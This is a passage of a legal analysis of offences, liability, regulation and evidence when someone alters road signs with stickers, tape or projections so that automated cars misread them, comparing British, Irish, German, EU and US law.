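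The Irish offence is similar but requires a more culpable state of mind. Under *Endangering traffic* in the Irish Statute Book, a person who interferes with a traffic device commits the offence only if they know that injury or damage may result, or are reckless about it. Section 22A requires only that the person intended the interference and that the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

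### What the Law Commissions proposed and Parliament adopted

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the rules for automated vehicles between 2018 and 2022. They asked whether new offences were necessary to deter interference. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports that of the 85 respondents who addressed this, 53 said yes and 13 said no. The Commissions nevertheless called the existing law "good enough for now".

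The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission later considered a specific offence of tampering with infrastructure that automated vehicles rely on. In the third consultation, 86% of respondents saw merit in the idea, but the Commissions rejected it in *Automated Vehicles* (2022). They reasoned that dangerous tampering already fell under section 22A, and that other tampering usually counted as criminal damage or computer misuse. They considered the remaining cases, such as splashing mud on a road sign, too minor for the criminal law.

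Stickers probably qualify as criminal damage more readily than mud does. English courts have treated water-soluble paint on a pavement as criminal damage, but not spit on a raincoat, which was easy to remove. Stickers that a council worker has to scrape off seem closer to the paint. A shadow or an infrared projection leaves no damage, so a prosecutor would have to rely on section 22A. The mud example assumes no obvious danger, but section 22A might apply if someone chose where to put the mud because they knew it would make cars misread the sign.

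The Commissions did find a gap in the law when interference leads to a death. In *R v Meeking*, a court upheld a manslaughter conviction based on section 22A. Critics objected that the section punishes what is essentially negligence, which should not be enough for that form of manslaughter. The Commissions therefore recommended an aggravated version of the section 22A offence for cases in which an automated vehicle kills or seriously injures someone. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant intended to interfere, but not that they intended to cause harm. Among respondents, 91% supported an aggravated offence.

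Parliament adopted this proposal in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, as a new section 22B with a maximum sentence of fourteen years. The prosecution must prove that the defendant committed the section 22A offence, that this caused an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction, and that the infraction caused death or serious injury. The stickered stop sign fits these requirements well, because driving past it without stopping is a traffic infraction.

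The provision was not yet in force in May 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the Act is expected to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027. Even then, section 22B will apply only to vehicles authorised as self-driving. If stickers mislead an ordinary car's driver assistance and someone dies, prosecutors will still have to use section 22A and manslaughter. One respondent called it unfair to treat the two kinds of vehicle differently, and the Commissions urged the government to consider covering both.

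Section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism to self-driving equipment and its software. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The extended offence should cover someone who rewrites the car's software, but probably not someone who alters a sign, because altering a sign doesn't change the equipment or its software.

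Sections 22A and 22B don't extend to Scotland, where prosecutors can use the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct. The offence is very flexible. In one case, a court convicted a farmer who had set fire to a field for a legitimate purpose and failed to act when the smoke drifted across a road and led to a collision.

### Road danger and computer sabotage in Germany

German law has separate offences for endangering traffic and for sabotaging computers. Section 315b of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who impairs road safety by destroying, damaging or removing installations or vehicles, by creating obstacles, or by a "similar, equally dangerous" interference. The act must also endanger another person's life or health, or property of significant value. The maximum sentence is normally five years, but someone who acts in order to cause an accident faces one to ten years.

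A traffic sign is an installation, so removing one is a straightforward case. Stickers may damage the sign, or a court could treat them as a similar interference. Either way, the danger has to be concrete. German courts look for something like a near-accident, in which only chance prevented harm. The cyclist's injury would meet this requirement. If the car ran the stop sign at an empty junction, the offence would not be complete, but German law also punishes attempting it.

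The stickers could also fall under a lesser offence. Section 145 makes it a crime to knowingly remove warning or prohibitory signs that serve to prevent accidents, to make them unrecognisable, or to distort their meaning. A court would have to decide whether a sign's meaning is distorted when people still read it correctly and only a machine misreads it. The question doesn't arise under Section 315b, which depends on the danger and not on what the sign means.

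Computer sabotage, under section 303b, raises much the same difficulties as the American statute. One form of the offence is entering or transmitting data with intent to harm someone, and thereby seriously disrupting data processing that is important to another person. The code defines data as information stored or transmitted in a form that people can't directly perceive, but anyone can see a sticker. A prosecutor could reply that the attacker enters data through the camera, much as a typist enters it through a keyboard. The defence would say that the car's owner, not the attacker, runs the camera that turns the sign into data.

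### Whether fooling machines needs its own rule

Existing offences cover most of the conduct a new law would target. In the British consultation, the Crown Prosecution Service was broadly satisfied with the existing law, and the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, complained that there were already too many statutes. A specific offence could also have gaps of its own if legislators wrote it before seeing any real cases.

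Supporters of new legislation answered that people should be able to tell what is criminal. The Senators of the College of Justice, Scotland's senior judges, warned that relying on offences written for human drivers could lead to long arguments about interpretation. For example, the Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 punishes shining a laser at a vehicle only if the beam dazzles or distracts a person in control, or is likely to. It doesn't protect an automated vehicle with nobody in control, even if the beam blinds its sensors. Section 22A could fill that gap, but only if the danger is obvious.

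FiveAI, a developer of automated vehicles, supported new offences but warned that they might draw attention to little-known methods of attack.

The harder problem is to write a rule that punishes the stickers but not harmless ways of fooling a machine. Calo and colleagues compare the founder with a shoplifter whose makeup makes a facial recognition camera identify her as someone else, although people in the shop still recognise her. Both change what a camera records to mislead software. The shoplifter is guilty of theft, but most people would presumably not want wearing the makeup to count as hacking, especially when someone does it only to protect their privacy.

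If a court held that putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a car was hacking, a traveller who wore makeup to defeat airport cameras could be at risk of prosecution too. Physical harm doesn't distinguish the two cases under the hacking statute, because a fooled car may hurt nobody and the statute doesn't always require harm when the computer belongs to the government. The statute also takes little account of an obvious difference that Calo and colleagues point out, which is that people may put makeup on their own faces but have no right to alter a stop sign.

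Road law does, because section 22A applies only to interference with the road, vehicles or traffic equipment, and only if it is obviously dangerous. Makeup in a shop meets neither condition. If legislators want to cover misleading posters and invisible light, the safest course is therefore to extend an offence of this kind. They could add anything a person places or projects near a road to mislead a vehicle, and keep the requirement of obvious danger.

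Clothing would still cause difficulty. A pattern designed to hide its wearer from surveillance cameras might also hide them from a car, and Gilmer and colleagues have raised the case of a pedestrian in a shirt with a road sign printed on it. Requiring an intention to mislead vehicles would protect people who only wanted privacy or liked the shirt, but it would also protect anyone who knew of the danger and didn't care. Legislators could make recklessness enough for an offence involving signs or projections, but require intention for clothing.

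### The exposure of researchers

Researchers deliberately alter signs to fool machines, but usually under conditions that don't break these laws. Someone who buys a stop sign, puts stickers on it and tests it on a closed track with the owner's permission doesn't deface an official sign or endanger the public. Putting the same stickers on a sign at a public junction could be an offence even if the aim was to improve safety. A researcher who needs results from real roads should get permission from the road authority and keep other traffic away.

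The American hacking statute has no exception for research. Calo and colleagues note that US copyright law exempts some good-faith research on encryption, and they recommend a similar exemption for testing AI systems. The legal risk to researchers has fallen since then. *Van Buren* narrowed the access offences, and in May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors that they "should decline prosecution" of good-faith security research, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) records.

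This policy offers less protection than an exemption would, because the department can change it and companies can still sue. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports that claims for breach of contract and interference with property have begun to fill the gap left by *Van Buren*. A researcher who has accepted a carmaker's software terms may therefore face more legal risk than someone who puts stickers on a sign and has no contract with the company. Extracting the car's software to design a white-box attack could also lead to claims under copyright and trade secret law.

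In Britain, one respondent to the consultation asked how the law would treat "white hat" hackers, who interfere with vehicles to find security flaws. Section 22A exempts people with "lawful authority or reasonable cause", which should help those who run carefully controlled tests. The Commissions considered adding a defence for work approved by the manufacturer but found it unnecessary. That defence was meant for repairs and maintenance, and would have done little for independent researchers, who may need to test a car without the manufacturer's approval.

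## Who answers for the harm when a car misreads an altered sign

A car that fails to stop at a stop sign covered in stickers breaks a rule only if the sign still imposes one. German case law is clear on whether it does, although the leading case is about a parked car.

A driver in Berlin parked where temporary signs banned stopping because of a street party the next day. The authorities had his car towed and charged him €125. He objected that the signs were not recognisable at a quick glance. Germany's Federal Administrative Court, the BVerwG, in its *Judgment of 6 April 2016*, treated a traffic sign as an official order that the authority announces by putting it up. The order binds every road user it concerns, whether or not they notice it, if an average motorist taking proper care could easily see it. Signs for moving traffic must be recognisable at a quick glance. The court sent the case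 back because the lower court had not established how high the signs were or which way they faced. In December 2025 a Munich court, VG München, restated the rule for parking signs in *Rechtmäßigkeit der Gebühren für polizeiliches Abschleppen im absoluten Haltverbot*.

An altered sign still binds if an average human motorist can read it, even if a machine can't. If people can still read "stop" under the stickers, a car that mistakes the sign for a speed limit is in the same position as a driver who missed it while looking at a phone. The sign also binds when the alteration is infrared light, which people can't see.

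McAfee's strip of tape is a harder case, because it made the 3 in 35 look more like an 8, and a passing driver might also read 85. The BVerwG cited an older ruling that a sign should not mislead a motorist even at a fleeting glance. It also held that the authority must prove a sign was visible enough, and advised authorities to keep records. If the tape would fool an average motorist too, the authority may not be able to enforce the limit.

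A false sign, by contrast, imposes no duty, because only the competent authority can make a binding order. In the Berlin case, a private organiser had put up the signs, but the court rejected the driver's objection to this because the district office had ordered the ban. The ban's validity still depended on how visible the signs were. No authority has ordered a DiffSign poster, so it has no legal force, even when a detector identifies it as a stop sign with high confidence. Braking hard for the poster may itself be unlawful, since German law forbids a driver with traffic behind to brake hard without a compelling reason.

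### The crash with driver assistance

Suppose a car passes a stickered stop sign without stopping and injures a cyclist. If the car had only driver assistance, the person at the wheel is "still fully responsible for the driving task", as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission put it. The cyclist can sue the driver for negligence, and the driver's insurer pays. Blaming the software for missing the sign is a poor defence, because the driver could have read it.

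The person who applied the stickers is also liable, separately from any criminal guilt. But the cyclist would have to find that person, who would need enough money to pay for a serious injury. The car's maker is easier to find and can usually pay.

An American case shows how a jury may divide the blame between driver and maker. In 2019 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver assistance ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction in Florida, killing a young woman. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, which said it would appeal. The sign in that case had not been altered, but if it had been, the jury would also have had to consider how much of the fault lay with the person who altered it. Tesla would probably have argued that it was a large share.

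### The crash with automated driving

In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer directly liable to the victim, and the first to pay, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The Act does this because ordinary motor insurance covers what a negligent driver owes, and there may be no negligent driver when a car drives itself.

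The insurer might argue that the stickers, not the car, caused the accident. This is unlikely to work, because the 2018 Act also covers accidents that the vehicle "partly caused". If the cyclist's losses are £500,000 and a court reduces the claim by a fifth because the cyclist had no lights, the insurer pays £400,000. It can then claim against anyone else who is liable to the cyclist, such as the person who applied the stickers or the maker of a defective car.

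Causation is less clear when a poster makes an automated car stop unnecessarily. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission discuss a case in which an automated car stops unexpectedly and a third car hits the one behind it. Respondents to their consultation disagreed about whether "caused" implies that the automated car was in some way at fault. The Commissions left the question to the courts, with the support of 38 of the 58 people and organisations that answered.

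The insurer also has to compensate an injured person in the driving seat, with some exceptions. The 2018 Act lets the policy exclude that person's claim if they failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. An update that corrects the misreading of stickered signs could fall under this rule. The insurer would still have to pay the cyclist, but it could recover the money from the person who failed to install the update, as far as the policy provides for it.

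The law leaves a gap in compensation for people harmed by uninsured self-driving cars. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain that the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, pays only where there is a claim against a driver. An uninsured self-driving car has no driver to claim against and no insurer liable to pay. The Commissions urged the government to close the gap before it authorised the first vehicles.

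No court has had to apply these rules to an altered sign. The 2018 Act covers a vehicle only after the government lists it as automated, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that the government had not listed any.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity, rather than the driver, has general responsibility to the state for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. Once the system is engaged, a person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and, with some exceptions, commits no offence through the way the car drives. This immunity will not take effect until the rest of the scheme does, which CMS expects in the second half of 2027.

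A user-in-charge might look up, see the stop sign and notice that the car isn't slowing down. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded that users should not have to react to events unless the car issues a demand to take over. Misreading the sign would not by itself prompt that demand. But German legislation requires users to respond to "obvious circumstances", so a user there who saw the error might have to brake.

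The 2024 Act counts a car as driving "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so the government can authorise a car that will sometimes make mistakes. But a single infraction, such as missing a stop sign, allows the government to suspend or withdraw the authorisation, though it doesn't have to. A misreading caused by a stranger's stickers might well lead to a milder response, such as an order to correct the software. The regulator can also fine the self-driving entity. If the entity had known about the weakness and withheld it from the regulator, it could be prosecuted, and for a more serious offence if someone died.

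When a robotaxi has no user-in-charge, another company could also be responsible for the harm, because a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If an operator's cars had already missed the same sign twice that morning, it would find it hard to justify sending a third car past it.

### Defective design in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and the states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Most people would presumably expect a driverless car to stop at a stop sign that they can read. But in California, for example, this test applies only where people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. A judge may decide that jurors have no such experience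 of how a neural network reacts to stickers.

The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law, requires a claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant's burden is lighter in California, where the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

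An alternative design is hard to find because some protections against stickers make the software worse at reading ordinary signs. Suppose that cars of one model read ten million signs a year, and 100 of those readings involve stickers that fool the software. A defence that prevented 90 of those errors but made the car misread one more ordinary sign in every thousand would add about 10,000 errors, so a jury would be unlikely to consider it safer. The claimant would do better to propose a check that doesn't change how the camera reads ordinary signs, such as slowing down when the map shows a stop sign that the camera hasn't found.

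The maker can also argue that the stranger's crime was a "superseding cause", meaning a later act that breaks the legal link between the design and the injury. American courts generally reject this argument when the crime is the danger the maker should have guarded against. For example, a lock manufacturer can't escape liability for a useless lock just because burglary is a crime. The dispute over altered signs is therefore largely about whether the maker should have expected them.

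### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December" to include the 9th itself. Cars marketed earlier stay under the 1985 law, so for years most crashes will involve cars that the new directive doesn't cover.

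A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. According to a recital in the European Union's final draft, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product can be defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. Recitals explain a directive's articles but are not binding rules. Neither the articles nor this recital mentions altered road signs, so a court would have to decide whether a system that stickers can mislead has a cybersecurity vulnerability. The claimant may not need to prove that it does, since a car that ignores legible stop signs could fail the general test of expected safety anyway.

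Under Article 13 of the directive, if a defect in the car and the stranger's act together caused the crash, the stranger's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes the cyclist. The corresponding recital gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is close to the sticker case. But the rule applies only if the car was defective, and a maker can still argue that the car was as safe as anyone could expect and that the stickers alone caused the crash.

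Under Article 13, the inattentive driver in the crash with driver assistance also counts as a third party to the cyclist, so the driver's negligence doesn't reduce the maker's liability. If the car was defective, the cyclist could claim the full amount from the maker, and the maker could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. But if the driver is injured, a court can reduce the driver's claim because of the driver's own fault.

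Warnings in the manual give the maker only limited protection. A recital states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. Honda's advice not to rely too much on sign recognition tells drivers about the feature's limits, but it wouldn't by itself protect Honda if the feature were defective. For products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must also consider whether the product failed to do so. A speed warning that doesn't go off because the car misread a sign seems to belong in this group.

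The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very difficult for a cyclist who has no access to the car's software, so the directive offers some help. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
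- the car breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Driving past a road sign is a foreseeable use. It is less clear that missing a sign with stickers on it is an "obvious malfunction", because the maker could argue that the software worked as designed on a sign that someone had tampered with.

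Another presumption applies when a case is so complex that the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then only has to show that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty and don't require the claimant to explain how the AI system works. A court may also find a car defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help claimants a great deal when cars share software, because a test on one car might support claims about others. The maker can rebut any of the presumptions.

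A maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so it doesn't matter whether the company's own engineers had read the research. The defence must also hold after the sale for as long as the maker can send the car software updates, because the directive treats the car as within the maker's control during that period. A company that sold a car in 2027 and could still update it in 2031 would have to account for research published by 2031. Member states may remove this defence by keeping existing rules or, for particular kinds of product, by adopting new ones.

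Makers also can't use the usual defence that the defect arose after the sale if the defect comes from software under their control or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. The directive doesn't require makers to provide updates, but they may have to pay for the damage if they don't.

The directive exempts a maker whose product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. A maker might try to use this exemption by citing the European speed-assistance rules, under which a real sign should take precedence over the map. But that preference appears in a recital, and it does not require software to read a 50 as an 80.

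A car isn't defective merely because a better product exists. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one car missed stickered stop signs that other cars read correctly. That comparison wouldn't by itself prove the vulnerable car defective, but it would be useful evidence that its maker could have avoided the weakness. If the camera was defective, its supplier may be liable alongside the carmaker.

### The authority that left the sign up

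Road authorities must maintain their signs, but this duty is designed around human readers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in the ruling that the BVerwG cited, required authorities to maintain signs so that a motorist can take them in at a glance. An inspector who sees a stop sign with a few stickers on it could reasonably conclude that it meets this standard.

A road authority would be easier to hold liable if it knew about the altered sign. In Texas, for example, a person can generally sue over a damaged sign only if the authority failed to correct it within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. If an operator had reported that its cars were failing to recognize a particular stop sign, the authority would struggle to argue that it had no reason to clean the sign. Without such a report, a claim against the authority would probably fail.

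English law is difficult for claimants too. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver argued that the council should have painted a warning on the road before a dangerous crest. The House of Lords held that the duty to maintain the highway did not include providing such warnings. A council that leaves a legible sign in place has a stronger defence than Calderdale had.

### What safety regulation requires

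Safety rules apply before anyone gets hurt, and breaking one can help a victim prove a defect. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, where appropriate through measures against "adversarial examples". That term would cover stickers on a stop sign.

But the article doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules and only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A cyclist therefore couldn't use a breach of Article 15 to have the car presumed defective. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, but for the same reason this would make little direct difference to carmakers.

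UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has covered all new cars in the EU since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, test the protections and keep watching for new attacks. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

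A sticker has a similar effect on a camera, but the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a pole is not such a threat. However, the manufacturer must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list, and researchers have published attacks on sign recognition for years. If a court agreed that the risk assessment should have covered these attacks, a manufacturer that left them out might have broken a mandatory safety requirement, and the court could presume a defect.

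A newer UN regulation covers automated driving as a whole. In its June 2026 consultation on safety principles, the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if adopted. It would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system and to present a structured argument, with evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The driving system would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer would find it difficult to meet that standard at a sign that careful people read correctly and its car does not, though the system's safety is judged over all its driving.

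The British draft principles use the same standard and require self-driving vehicles to comply with road signs. They leave out resistance to cyberattacks, which the government plans to cover in other rules. Both sets of rules could leave out altered signs, because obeying a sign is part of driving behaviour but coping with stickers on it looks like a security issue. Regulators will have to make sure that someone tests how vehicles respond to altered signs.

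The United States has no federal standard for how well a car must read signs. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the safety regulator, can demand a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, under an order that NHTSA relaxed somewhat in June 2025. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Such a notice would record that a car had failed to stop at a stop sign, even if nobody yet suspected that stickers on the sign had misled it.

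### A stranger's crime or a known weakness

The makers' best argument is that a stranger committed a crime that no reasonable company had to plan for. They can point out that no public record shows such an attack causing a crash on an ordinary road. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack never fooled the car. A maker of automated cars might add its overall safety record. Waymo research cited by the Department for Transport found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles.

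A maker can hardly claim that nobody could have imagined the crime, because the weakness has been public since 2017. Harman, a supplier to carmakers, fooled a production car with printed signs in 2019, and McAfee did it with a piece of tape in 2020. NHTSA's non-binding cybersecurity guidance of 2022 tells manufacturers to consider "road sign modification", and the European rules on speed assistance also mention "manipulated" signs.

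Whether a particular maker should have known that its own car was vulnerable is a separate question. An experiment on a research classifier shows a general danger, but most published designs don't work on most cars. A maker that tested its cars against a range of altered signs and found no problem would have a respectable defence in an American court, even if a new pattern later succeeded. A maker that never tested would have a much weaker one. The maker of the car that failed in Wang's tests is in a worse position still, because the researchers informed the companies concerned.

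A good safety record is also only a partial defense. It matters to whether a government should allow the cars on the road, but the cyclist's claim concerns one feature of the design, and a car that prevents many crashes may still have a defect that causes a few. The record is a stronger defense if the proposed remedy would make the car less safe overall, as in the example with 10,000 extra errors.

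What each side has to prove depends on the route the claim takes.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | How the other side can answer |
|---|---|---|
| British insurer, car driving itself | The car at least partly caused the accident and the damage | The car did not cause it, or the victim was partly at fault |
| US maker, usual risk-benefit test | A foreseeable risk, a reasonable alternative design, and that the design caused the injury | The alternative would be worse overall, or the crime was a superseding cause |
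| EU maker, new directive | Defect, damage and causal link, with presumptions in some cases | The car was as safe as people could expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect |

The "unforeseeable crime" argument is therefore of little use to a British insurer and strongest in an American court. Under the European directive, the maker could still use it to dispute how much safety people were entitled to expect, but the defence based on scientific knowledge looks weak for a car marketed nine years after the first sticker experiment. That maker would do better to argue that its car was reasonably safe or that the stickers did not contribute to the crash.

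## What a court can make of the car's own record

Whether stickers on a sign contributed to a crash is a question of fact, and some of the best evidence may be inside the car. A full record would contain the label the software chose, its confidence in that label, the camera image, the time and place, and the software version. An engineer with this record could run the same software on the image and see whether it made the same mistake. A court with only the label would know that the software had read the sign as "80", for example, but not why.

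### What cars keep and who can get it

No general rule requires a car to keep all of that. New cars in the European Union must have an event data recorder, which saves data from the moments around a crash. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 lists the car's speed, braking, position and tilt and the state of its safety systems, but not sign labels or camera pictures. These recorders typically cover about five seconds before the impact, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. The data may show that a car was doing 80 km/h in a village, but the sign it misread could have been a kilometre back.

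For automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 requires a second recorder. It records events such as when the system took control and when it signalled the driver to take over, along with the date, time and software version. This helps to establish who was driving, but not what the camera detected. California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to store its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Those data should include camera pictures, and at 50 km/h they would cover the last 400 metres or so. But a recorder triggered only by a collision will save nothing if the car runs a stop sign without hitting anything.

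Manufacturers may collect much more data than the law requires, so the dispute is often about who can get access to it. In the United States, under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order. The European regulation makes anonymised recorder data available to national authorities for accident research and analysis, which may not extend to proving one cyclist's claim. The EU's Data Act lets users of connected products obtain data that the products generate. However, one of its recitals excludes information that a company derives with complex proprietary algorithms, so a car's owner may have a better claim to the camera image than to the software's classification of the sign. An injured cyclist isn't the car's user and would need a court to order disclosure.

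Even a party to a lawsuit may struggle to get the data. In the Florida case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find key data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert they hired recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose.

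### Why a label is awkward evidence

Courts test human witnesses by putting them under oath and letting the other side question them. The rule against hearsay protects this procedure by generally excluding a person's out-of-court statement when a party offers it to prove that what the person said is true. A court can't put a label in a car's log under oath or question it, and the hearsay rule doesn't cover the label because software produced it, not a person.

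Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) gives an example of how American courts have dealt with the problem. Border officers arrested a man who said he had still been in Mexico. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. The appeals court accepted that the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had put it on the map by hand. Because a program had placed it, the court treated it more like a physical object, so the prosecution mainly had to show that the marker was what they claimed it was.

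Roth argues that this overlooks how a machine's output can mislead. A person may lie, forget, misperceive or speak ambiguously. A machine doesn't forget in the same way, but its design may make its output false, its output may be unclear, or its analysis may be wrong. Roth calls these "black box dangers" because they are harder to notice when nobody can examine the process. All three could affect a sign log. A car designed to assume the most common limit will be wrong when a special limit applies, a logged "80" may come from either the camera or the map, and a few stickers may make the car misread a sign.

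Calling the programmer as a witness doesn't solve the problem, because the programmer never saw the sign. An expert who only repeats the machine's output may make matters worse by leading the jury to think somebody has checked it. Roth adds in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that fact-finders may overlook errors because such tools appear objective. The software's confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network can be very confident in its wrong answers to altered pictures.

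But some uses of a log don't depend on the machine being right. Roth separates machine output that a party offers as true from output offered for another purpose. If a prosecutor uses the label "50" to prove that a driver broke a limit of 50, the case depends on the camera having read the sign correctly. If the injured cyclist uses the label "80" to prove that the car misread a 50 sign, the label only has to be a genuine record of what the software did, so the log can be strong evidence about the car even when it is weak evidence about the road.

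*AI in the Courtroom* (2020), by the Swiss law professor Sabine Gless, examines a similar problem with driver assistance, mainly through the example of a system that monitors the driver for drowsiness. After a crash, a prosecutor might use the system's alerts as evidence that the driver was too tired to drive. But manufacturers build these systems as consumer products to improve safety, and nobody has tested them as instruments for proving guilt. A false alarm that does little harm on the road could contribute to a wrongful conviction. Speed limit warnings would have the same weakness if used as evidence.

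Gless compares American trials, where each side tests the other's evidence, with German ones, where the judges must investigate the facts themselves and often appoint an expert. An expert can ask better technical questions than a lawyer can, but still needs access to the system, and a defendant may have little chance to challenge a report based on data that only the manufacturer holds. *Ca(r)veat Emptor*, a 2022 article by Gless, Xuan Di and Emily Silverman, proposed collecting data from many drivers so that a defendant could compare the car's output with its behaviour elsewhere. For a road sign, the most useful comparison would be with other cars' readings of the same sign.

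### What an "80" in the log proves

Suppose a car's log shows "80" where a 50 sign stood, and a court wants to know whether someone had altered the sign. Assume the software misreads an intact 50 sign as 80 on 2% of passes and an altered one on 80%. Assume also that one sign in 10,000 is altered, and that cars pass all signs equally often. A million passes would then produce these results.

| Sign | Passes | Logs showing "80" |
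|---|---|---|
| Intact | 999,900 | 19,998 |
| Altered | 100 | 80 |

Of the 20,078 wrong logs, 80, or about 0.4%, come from altered signs. The misreading is 40 times as likely at an altered sign as at an intact one, but intact signs are so much more common that they account for nearly all the errors.

Now suppose the police find stickers on the sign, and that this raises the probability of alteration to 50% before anyone looks at the log. Among 1,000 such passes, 500 involve altered signs and produce 400 logs of "80", while the other 500 produce 10. Alteration now accounts for 400 of the 410 logs, or about 98%.

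The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the log = odds before the log × (0.80 / 0.02)

The log multiplies the odds of an attack by 40 in both cases, from 1:9,999 to about 1:250 without the stickers, and from 1:1 to 40:1 with them. Since the log is the same in both, the difference comes entirely from the physical sign. A lawyer who presented the log alone as proof of an attack would be wrong in about 249 of 250 cases.

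The even bet is an assumption that a court would have to examine. A band's sticker in one corner should count for much less than a pattern that matches a published attack. The best check is for an expert to run the same software version on the stored picture, then on a picture of the clean sign from the same distance and angle. If the software reads "80" with the stickers and "50" without them, the stickers probably caused the misreading, whatever the person who put them there intended. Eykholt and colleagues used this comparison in the laboratory, and it requires the picture as well as the label.

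Earlier logs from the same place can help too. If cars with this software had misread the sign on only 0.2% of passes before the date in question, the car's log would multiply the odds of alteration by 400 instead of 40. Without other evidence, the probability of alteration would still be only about 4%. Several logged misreadings by the same model of car would add less than they seem to, because a badly placed or faded sign could have caused them all.

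Average accuracy can mislead a court in the other direction. With these numbers, the software reads about 98.0% of all signs correctly, whether or not the altered ones are counted, because so few signs are altered. But it reads an altered sign correctly at most 20% of the time, so a manufacturer's proof of 98% accuracy would be almost no evidence of how the car reads a sign with stickers designed to fool it.

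### What speed cameras have taught the courts

Courts already convict large numbers of drivers on the evidence of machines. German courts rely on a doctrine called the standardized measurement procedure, which the Federal Court of Justice developed in the 1990s. A procedure qualifies if rules fix its conditions and steps so closely that the same circumstances should produce the same result. The national metrology institute tests each type of speed camera, and the police must use it according to the instructions. The court then only has to state which method the police used and how much it subtracted for measurement error, unless there are concrete signs that something went wrong.

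This saves courts from hiring an expert for every speeding ticket. But drivers have to point to a specific error, and the authorities hold the data that might reveal one. In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a driver who had asked for measurement data that were not in the case file. The lower courts had refused, and the Constitutional Court found that this violated the driver's right to a fair trial. It left the doctrine in place but held that drivers may in principle see such information even if the authority has not put it in the file, provided they ask early, say what they want, and show how it could matter to the charge.

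A right to see data is of little use if the machine has deleted them. In 2019 the constitutional court of Saarland, a small German state, barred the use of speed measurements from a device that did not store the raw data needed to check them. Most other German courts declined to follow that ruling.

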